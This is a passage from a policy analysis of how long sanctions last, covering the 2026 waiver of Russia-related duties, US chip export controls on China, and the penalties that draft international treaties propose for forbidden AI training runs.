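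Fuel prices may also explain the waiver. Singh and Ward (2026), in *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*, report analysts' view that the duties could have pushed up oil prices weeks before the midterm elections, when the war with Iran had already made fuel expensive. They also describe Trump as warming towards Russia and criticising Ukraine's president. Shortly before the waiver, he had announced a deal with Vladimir Putin for Russia to supply diesel to the United States and world markets, which he called necessary to bring prices down. Concern about fuel prices would account for both the waiver and the diesel deal, and it applies to China as well as India. This explanation attributes the waiver mainly to T, the sender's own trade losses, whereas the official statements emphasise V, the diplomatic value of Russia and India. Without the certification,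 it is not possible to say how much each counted.

### What Congress and the courts of law could still do

Members of both parties objected. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, asked what part of a law "passed 86-11 by the Senate" the president did not understand. Representative French Hill of Arkansas asked for a classified briefing on the reasons. Don Bacon, a retiring Republican from Nebraska, predicted that many members would refuse to fund Trump's other plans. But PBS News' *Trump's decision to waive Russian sanctions outrages Congress* (2026) reported that nobody expected a quick response from Congress, which was away until after the election. The 86 senators who voted for the duties had no simple way to make the president collect them.

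The diesel deal met more resistance. On 11 October, seven senators, four of them Republicans, said it conflicted with a 2022 law barring Russian energy imports until Russia ends its aggression against Ukraine (Wolfe and Zengerle, 2026, *US Republicans, Democrats want Trump to reverse course on Russia diesel*). Two days later, twelve senators, half of them Republicans, sent Trump a letter calling the deal "a gift to our adversary" and asking him to rescind it (Xinhua, 2026, *Bipartisan U.S. senators urge Trump to rescind diesel deal with Russia*). The Congressional Research Service had already noted that the new act did not appear to repeal the import ban.

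By early November the plan was faltering. State and federal officials warned that anyone handling the shipments could face legal consequences, and two tankers bound for the United States changed course, according to PBS News' *Tankers carrying Russian diesel change course* (2026). The president wanted to be rid of both the 2022 ban and the 2026 duties, for much the same reasons, but the ban had held for more than four years while the duties had never taken effect. This was partly because relief from the ban depends on what Russia does, whereas relief from the duties depends on what the president thinks the national interest requires. The government also had to start collecting the duties, while the ban worked as long as shipping companies and port operators were afraid of breaking it.

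## Whether control of advanced chips would make a penalty last

Replacement suppliers weakened most of the older penalties. Japanese and European firms took over American business in India and Pakistan after 1998, and India and China bought much of the Russian oil that Europe refused after 2022. Some researchers expect a penalty on AI development to last longer because it could withhold specialised chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, and very few firms can make the chips or the machines that produce them. Researchers call a stage of a supply chain a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that they can cut off a buyer.

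The United States has used these chokepoints against China since October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on whether such a cutoff lasts.

### The stages of the supply chain

Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats this concentration as central to controlling them. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to produce AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

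| Stage | Main firms | What a cutoff stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD (United States); Huawei (China) | Sales of new chips | Chips the target already owns |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (United States); Siemens (Germany) | New licences and updates | Installed copies, for a time |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced type; Nikon, Canon (Japan) | New machines and, if governments insist, repairs | Machines already delivered |
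| Other factory equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | New machines and spare parts | Machines already delivered |
| Manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | Orders placed abroad | The target's own factories |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (United States); CXMT (China) | New deliveries | Stockpiles |
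| Rented computing | Cloud companies and data centres in many countries | Access, almost at once | Work the customer can move to its own chips |

Rented access is the easiest kind to end. In 2026 the American government sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The cutoff took effect immediately, but it also affected customers who had done nothing wrong.

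Chips that the target has already bought are much harder to control than new ones, because they work for years without the seller's help. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) judges that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. A cutoff imposed after a forbidden training run would therefore hinder the next run, but the target could still use the finished model.

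Supporters of chip controls have three reasons to expect them to last. The target has nowhere else to buy, so a sender that keeps the penalty does not lose customers to a competitor. Few governments have to agree, which reduces the risk that the coalition will unravel. The penalty also grows with time, since a state that cannot buy new chips falls further behind each year. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states might enforce an AI agreement, adds that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today because they are too large and complex. Its proposed regime would presume that any transfer of chips to a state outside the agreement is forbidden, and in the worst case would halt new chip production.

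The same concentration also gives reasons to doubt that the penalty would last. If one company makes most of the sales, it bears most of the loss, so it has a strong motive to lobby for relief. The wheat growers of 1998 needed an act of Congress, but a chip company needs to persuade only the president. A cutoff that depends on a few governments also fails if one of them changes its mind.

### Four years of American controls

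On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Nvidia responded with slightly weakened chips for the Chinese market. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to those chips a year later, and Nvidia designed another weakened chip, the H20.

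American controls on equipment would have done little if Dutch and Japanese companies had kept selling. Both governments agreed to join in early 2023, but Japan's rules took effect 289 days after the American ones and the Dutch rules 329 days after. In the meantime, Chinese firms bought Dutch machines in large numbers. The table gives the dates of the main steps and, for each loosening, the number of days since the restriction began.

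| Date | Step | Days | Reason given for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | United States restricts advanced chips and equipment for China | – | – |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan restricts 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment | – | – |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands restricts more of ASML's machines | – | – |
| 17 November 2023 | United States tightens the limits and covers more countries, including the Gulf states | – | – |
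| 2 December 2024 | United States restricts high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | – | – |
| 15 January 2025 | United States publishes the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system | – | – |
| 9 April 2025 | United States requires a licence for the H20 | – | – |
| 13 May 2025 | United States announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule | 118 | Competition and diplomacy: harm to American innovation and to relations with partners |
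| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces that it will get H20 licences | 96 | Diplomacy: China's shipments of critical materials |
| 19 November 2025 | United States approves up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips each for a company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia | 733 | Alliance and competition: partnerships built on American technology |
| 15 January 2026 | United States opens H200 sales to China to case-by-case review | 1,196 | Competition: keeping America's technological lead; a 25 percent tariff adds revenue |
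| By November 2026 | China limits imports of the H200 and Nvidia stops shipping it | – | – |
| 19 November 2026 | United States restricts remote access and five more countries, and formally removes most of the diffusion rule | 673 for the diffusion rule | – |

The diffusion rule hardly had time to work. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also put the weights of some advanced models, the numbers a model learns in training, under export control. Industry and allied governments protested, and BIS dropped the rule two days before most companies had to comply. BIS then took 18 months to remove the text, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters spent that time unsure which parts still applied.

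The restriction on Nvidia's H20 is the clearest case of a chip penalty giving way under pressure from the target. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for cars, motors and weapons, and it restricted their export in April 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that Nvidia's sales had to resume to get Chinese materials flowing again, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Control of chips gives a sender little security if the target controls a supply that the sender needs. The month after Lutnick's statement, the Trump administration agreed to license the sales in return for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from them, which gave the US Treasury its own interest in the relief.

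BIS applied a similar idea to the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that American buyers had enough supply and that shipments to China did not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before going to China, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff on entry.

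Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. If the tariff had applied to the full sale price, it would have raised about $600 million that quarter. BIS said one purpose of the change was to "maintain the United States' technological superiority", which is an odd reason for selling a rival better chips. The Reuters report points to two more convincing explanations, a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

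China then refused much of what the United States had agreed to sell. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible by July, although more buyers had licences. In November about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and Nvidia had no plans for further shipments. Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology. If the punishment interval is counted until the target gets back what it lost, it can therefore continue after the sender relents, because the target learned from the cutoff not to rely on the seller.

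None of these steps allowed China to buy Nvidia's best chips. The H200 belongs to a generation that began shipping in 2022, and ASML has never been allowed to sell its most advanced machines to China. After more than four years the core restrictions remain in place, while sales of older chips have been allowed or blocked depending on the state of trade talks. India's first exemption in 1998 came after 62 days, while China waited 1,196 days for relief on a chip as strong as the H200, which gives some support to the view that chip controls last longer. But the ban on the H20, which China was buying in quantity at the time, lasted only 96 days.

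### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent the chips they could not buy. On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule to close this route, and it took effect three days later. The rule's stated aim, quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), was to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries.

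The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, BIS also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, countries that Lutnick judged to pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

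The rule's timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sender eases off whenever it wants something from the target. The rule came days before Trump was due to meet Xi (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The Chinese commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). Domestic politics probably mattered more than diplomacy that week. Huang had just resigned from Nvidia after reports about his links to a business associate at Megaspeed, a Chinese company. Reports also linked that associate to $12 billion of chip deals, and some of the chips may have gone to China.

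It is too early to know whether the rule will hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that by 5 December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. Those losses give cloud and server companies the same reason to seek relief that Nvidia had.

BIS can tighten or loosen chip controls quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let it open H200 sales in January and restrict remote access in November without first asking for comments, and it does not have to show that China's conduct has changed. That speed would help a sender punish a forbidden run, but it would make the punishment just as easy to end.

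### Smuggling and rented computing

Export controls govern sales, and BIS cannot see where a chip ends up after delivery. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls assume that officials can check who uses a chip, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a barred company from renting equivalent computing. The controls themselves do not give officials any of these abilities.

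Smugglers have used the gap. Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025, according to *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes using mobile networks to tie chips to authorised locations. On 1 October 2026 American agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server business in California. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork about the buyers. In such cases investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

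SemiAnalysis estimates the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total, nearly nine times the power of the computing equipment running at Huawei's flagship data centre. Any such estimate is uncertain because smugglers hide their sales.

Renting is the larger route, at least until the new rule takes hold. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, puts the foreign computing power China uses remotely at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A rule that ended this remote use would do more damage than most earlier rules. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to adapt by training their models at home and running them abroad.

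### How far Chinese production can replace imports

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Together they will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's own output, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half the arithmetic of an H100, which first shipped in 2022.

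Part of Huawei's output also comes from stocks that a lasting cutoff would exhaust. Epoch AI estimates that memory stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in 2025 will run out after going into about 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processor dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's computing output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling ten times as much memory as China makes would raise it to only about 11 percent in 2028. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's best machines and will probably not match TSMC's chips this decade.

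These figures support the claim that a chip penalty becomes harsher with time, and they also explain why relief is tempting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A single sanctioning state could therefore undo years of the penalty by allowing such exports.

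Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published by Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on the roofs in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use. They combined this with data on Huawei's chip sales and concluded that about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips were operating there. Together these equal about 81,000 H100 chips, with a plausible range from 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

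A site much smaller than the world's largest could still break a rule about training runs. If an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, Horinger could carry out about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at full speed. Even at a third of that speed, a run would pass 10^26 FLOP, the level that Belfield describes as a standard for extra scrutiny. American controls have kept China behind the United States but not below a fixed compute threshold, and a red line would probably be a threshold of that kind.

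DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, has moved slowly towards Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis reported earlier that it still ran most of its models on Western hardware, and that trying to use Huawei's chips had delayed training of its next model. In December 2026, according to TechNode, the company said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. It is also planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of Ascend 950DT chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Running a model is easier than training one, so live traffic on Ascend does not prove that DeepSeek could train its best models without Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says that it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

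*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei shelved its plans to sell Ascend chips abroad in September 2026 because Chinese companies want more of them than it can make. For now, a third country cut off by the United States and its allies could not turn to China for chips. A chip penalty would therefore be strongest against middle-sized states without a chip industry.

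Better training methods weaken the penalty in every country. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 81,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 after three years. A state limited to its existing chips would fall behind the frontier but could still reach abilities that other states had tried to forbid.

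### Why a rival's controls are an imperfect guide

The United States imposed chip controls on China in October 2022 to limit what a competitor could do, not because China had broken an agreed rule, and US officials say so. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the remote-access rule as a way to "protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) likewise describes the controls as a means to constrain military and commercial advances by potential adversaries. Nothing China could do, short of ceasing to be a rival, would entitle it to relief.

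In the inequality used earlier for the commitment problem, a sender keeps a penalty while its reputation for punishing, R, is worth more than the lost trade and help, T + V. Rivalry adds another gain, D, the value to the sender of keeping the target weak, so the condition becomes

R + D > T + V

In the invented example, R was 10 and a partner with a war on its border had T + V of 13, so the sender gave in. If the target were a rival and D were 5, the sender would hold out. A penalty on a friendly state for a forbidden training run would lack D, so the American record with China would overstate how long such a penalty might last. The Gulf approvals fit this reading, since Washington allowed sales of its best chips to partners while still refusing them to China.

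An agreed rule could also make the penalty stronger. The Dutch and Japanese governments joined the American controls under pressure and at a cost to their own companies. They might act faster and relent less easily if they had helped write the rule and believed a breach endangered them too. A rule with a stated condition for lifting the penalty would give the target a reason to comply, which the chip controls do not. Belfield proposes allowing only countries that meet international safety standards to import the most advanced chips. Countries would then keep access as long as they complied, and a breach would end it without a new decision to punish.

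However, the existing controls on China have already weakened this penalty, because other states cannot punish a forbidden training run by withholding chips they do not sell. They could still cut off older chips, rented computing, memory and machine repairs. The threat would be stronger if the United States first relaxed its controls in return for China's agreement to a red line, although China could then stockpile supplies, as it did with Dutch chipmaking machines in 2023.

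## What penalties for a forbidden AI training run would look like and how long they might last

China has not agreed to an AI red line, and the United States has not offered to relax its chip controls in exchange for one. The two governments have only started talking. But several researchers have drafted treaties that would ban large training runs, and their drafts give some idea of how other states might penalize a violator and for how long.

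### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings, a Washington research institute, calls them a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed.

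Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). When Xi visited the White House in September, he urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). The two governments still agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", so named because Trump dislikes the word AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments said its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

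Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and, according to Trump, discussed superintelligence. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

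As of early December 2026, no agreement between the two countries limits training runs or sets a penalty for one. A penalty would also compete with the trade measures discussed in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance, Trump and Xi discussed about $60 billion of tariff cuts, larger Chinese purchases of American farm goods and an extension of the trade truce that expires in January. American farm sales led to the first exemption in 1998. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already thought that new American chip curbs could strain the truce, and Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and those curbs as unsettled.

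### The penalties in the draft treaties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone uses current methods to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. The draft calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

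Scher's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10^24. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which name a limit. Two set it at 10^27 FLOP, one sets it at 10^25, and Scher's is the lowest. A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore be a grave breach under two of the proposals but would only need a licence under the other two. Governments that disagree about how dangerous a run is will also disagree about how long to punish it.

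Scher and colleagues propose a response that escalates in steps. A government that suspects a breach notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the coalition's Executive Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, governments would have to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before taking Protective Actions.

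| Penalty | What the violator loses | How other states could relent |
|---|---|---|
| End of chip sales | Growth in its computing power | License weaker or older chips |
| Surrender of chips it owns | The means to repeat the run | Return them or sell replacements |
| Withdrawal of a developer's licence | One company's right to train models | Let another company take over the work |
| Trade, asset and visa sanctions | Income and contacts abroad | Grant exemptions or waivers |
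| Loss of shared benefits or security guarantees | Access to permitted AI, or protection | Resume cooperation without announcing it |
| Remote shutdown of chips | Use of the chips at once | Supply new ones, if the shutdown is permanent |
| Sabotage or military strike | Buildings and machines | Allow the state to rebuild |

Four of the eight proposals include kill switches that would disable chips remotely, three include export controls on AI chips, and two would license developers or users. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as rewards for joining, which a coalition could presumably withdraw. *How to Catch a GPU* covers the process up to the point when inspectors detect a breach, but not what response would deter one.

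A chip cutoff would also need Taiwan's cooperation, but Taiwan could not easily join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

### Who could block, excuse or escape a penalty

At first, the Executive Council in Scher's draft would have two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. Either could therefore block an inspection of a suspected site or a finding against itself or a friendly state. A veto would prevent a joint penalty, but it would not hide a breach, because each government would keep investigating with its own intelligence services.

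The same rule would make a joint penalty hard to lift. The draft sets no end date for the measures that follow a violation, and ending them would presumably require another decision by both governments. The snapback on Iran was similar, since relief required more agreement than punishment did. But the Council can only "call for sanctions", which each government would impose under its own laws, including any waiver its legislature had allowed. An American president could lift the American sanctions while China insisted that the penalty was still in force.

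Military and cyber action would have a clearer end. A government could act without the Council's prior approval, but it would have to publish its conditions for stopping and stop once they were met. The Council would review the action afterwards, and again neither member could be outvoted.

A technical body could exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training but a council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. A simple majority would decide most questions, and two thirds would have to approve an exemption for a type of activity. These rules would let other states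 penalise a great power or its partner, but would also give the great powers a reason not to join.

The drafts differ most on withdrawal. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face military action afterwards if it worked towards superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice. He notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If an outsider suddenly bought enough chips to compete, a member that had to wait longer could lose its lead before it was free to respond.

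Under Scher's terms, a state that leaves openly is certain to lose its chips, while a state that stays and cheats loses them only if others detect the run and both Council members agree to punish it. Unless detection is nearly certain, the expected penalty for cheating is smaller than the penalty for leaving. Finke similarly argues that a treaty that leaves governments too little freedom makes violations more likely. But an easy exit would let a state escape the penalty by withdrawing shortly before its run.

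### A chip cutoff on the 1998 schedule

The dates of American relief for India after its nuclear tests, 62, 178 and 1,228 days, give a rough schedule for a chip cutoff. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide was growing 2.5-fold a year. Suppose that total capacity grows at the same rate, that the violator would have kept pace with it, and that the violator neither makes nor smuggles any chips during the cutoff. After *d* days it holds this share of the capacity it expected:

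share = 2.5^(−d/365)

The share is 86 percent on day 62, 64 percent on day 178 and 5 percent on day 1,228. The table varies the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Day 62 | Day 178 | Day 1,228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold growth, no new chips | 86% | 64% | 5% |
| 4-fold growth, no new chips | 79% | 51% | 1% |
| 2-fold growth, no new chips | 89% | 71% | 10% |
| 1.2-fold growth, no new chips | 97% | 91% | 54% |
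| 2.5-fold growth, a tenth of the usual new chips still arrive | 87% | 68% | 14% |
| 2.5-fold growth, a quarter of them still arrive | 89% | 73% | 28% |
| 2.5-fold growth, no new chips, a tenth of old chips fail each year | 84% | 61% | 3% |

Total capacity is probably growing somewhat faster than 2.5-fold a year for now, because sales grew even faster in 2023. But a treaty could slow that growth sharply. Scher and colleagues would let the Council cap chip production, and if capacity grew only 1.2-fold a year, a violator would still have more than half of its expected capacity after 1,228 days. A cap that made breaches harder would therefore weaken the penalty for them.

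Smuggling and domestic production limit how far a chip cutoff can reduce the violator's share. If a quarter of the usual new chips still reach it, its share cannot fall below a quarter of its usual level, however long the cutoff lasts. Even a small leak matters more as the penalty goes on.

Adding up the computing that the violator misses is another way to measure the penalty. By day 62, it has lost as much as its original chips could do in about five days. The loss grows to 46 days' worth by day 178 and more than 19 years' worth by day 1,228. In the earlier hypothetical, a dependent state went ahead if it expected to suffer 60 percent of the full penalty. A chip cutoff would have to last about 1,060 of the 1,228 days to impose 60 percent of the full loss, and relief on day 178 would prevent over 99 percent of it. These figures overstate the effect of early relief if the first missing chips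 matter most, as they might for a state with an urgent project. They still suggest that early relief would weaken a chip cutoff more than it weakened the sanctions on India.

The violator would also recover quickly. If it resumed buying at its planned pace after 178 days, without making up the chips it missed, it would hold 86 percent of its expected capacity a year later. Even after 1,228 days, a year of normal purchases would bring it back to 62 percent.

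A cutoff of chip sales would not stop the violator from repeating the run, because the violator would keep the chips it had. At full speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, or in three and a half days at a third of that speed. To prevent a second run, a coalition would have to take or disable the chips, a much harsher demand than ending sales.

### Three possible violators

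A breach by a small partner would be the easiest test of these views, and a breach by a great power would be the hardest. The table shows the likely result if one view were entirely right.

| Violator | Strategic value decides | The threat decides | The rules decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner that imports all its chips | First exemption within months | It rarely breaks the rule, if it expects a long cutoff | Its patron can prevent a joint penalty, but cannot easily end one |
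| A large state courted by rivals | Relief as soon as one rival offers it | Weak deterrence | The penalty lasts if neither rival can lift it alone |
| The United States or China | Little or no lasting penalty | Fear that the other will resume training | No joint penalty, as each has a veto |

If the first violator is a rich American ally with large data centres and no chip industry, it would resemble the dependent states in Miller's theory, so a believable threat should keep it from trying. But American chip and cloud companies would lose sales as soon as the penalty began and would ask Washington for relief. The United States restored India's civilian credit after 178 days and reversed its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip after 96 days. If the ally thought it would get similar treatment, it could expect to have at least 64 percent of its planned capacity when sales resumed.

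An American veto might protect an ally from penalties altogether. If the United States refused to call the run a violation, China could punish the ally alone, but Chinese companies have few AI chips to spare for export and so little to withhold. If the United States agreed to a penalty, China could later block its formal removal, perhaps to hurt an American partner. Washington would probably then waive its own measures. A reasonable guess is that the first exemption would come within three months and most of the relief within a year, unless the run had frightened the American government.

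The second violator might be a country like India, which the United States, China and Russia all have reasons to court. The two coalition leaders would then be competing for its favour. Suppose the penalty is worth 6 units to each leader if both keep it, 3 if only one does and nothing if neither does. A leader that relents alone also gains 5 units from the violator's favour, and the other loses 4.

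| | Joint penalty worth 6 to each leader | Joint penalty worth 12 to each leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep it | 6 each | 12 each |
| One relents | 8 for the leader that relents, −1 for the other | 11 for the leader that relents, 2 for the other |
| Both relent | 0 each | 0 each |

In the first case, each leader does better by relenting, whatever the other does, and both end up with nothing. In the second, each does better by keeping the penalty, which happens whenever it is worth more than 10 units. A penalty on a courted state would therefore last only if both leaders saw the forbidden run as a serious danger, because their rivalry would otherwise lead them to drop it. The quick collapse of opposition to India's nuclear exemption in 2008 is a discouraging precedent. Barnett also warns that the United States and China could no longer count on their allies to go along with them if more states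 aligned with neither.

Sanctions matter least in the third case. If China carried out a forbidden run, the United States could tighten controls that it already applies for other reasons, and China could again restrict rare earths. If the United States carried out the run, other governments would have to punish the country that designs most of the chips and protects many of those governments. Neither penalty seems likely to last. Finke assumes that no member could halt another's AI development, so a violation would mainly damage the violator's reputation. He adds that reputation matters more if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which he considers uncertain. A government that expected its new model to give it a decisive lead might not care about its reputation.

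If one great power carried out a forbidden training run, the other would probably respond by resuming its own training. That penalty would not erode, because the country imposing it would want to continue, but it would end the rule it was meant to defend. Both governments would know this in advance, which is a better reason to expect compliance than any threat of sanctions, provided that each could see what the other was doing.

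### How a training run differs from a nuclear test

India and Pakistan announced their nuclear tests, but a forbidden training run could finish months before anyone noticed it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hidden sites get harder to find as they shrink. Late discovery delays the penalty and gives a reluctant sender room to dispute the violation. In 1998 Clinton could not deny that India had tested, but a president who needed the violator's cooperation could say that the logs were incomplete or that the run had stayed just under the limit. Governments would have less need for waivers if they could decline to find a violation, as American presidents did when India bought Russian missiles.

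The trained model also remains, and Barnett argues that no government could prove to others that it had deleted every copy. The best openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training scatters copies across many chips. He thinks other states would at least have to monitor the developer's chip use and watch for attempts to move the model, and even that might come too late.

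It is hard to say when the penalty should end, because senders could not verify that the violator had destroyed its model. They would have to keep the penalty indefinitely or accept a substitute, such as the surrender of the violator's large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues list verified surrender among the conditions for stopping military or cyber action. Surrender is a better test than deletion because inspectors can count chips, but a state that gave up its large clusters could still run the finished model on the few small machines that the treaty permits.

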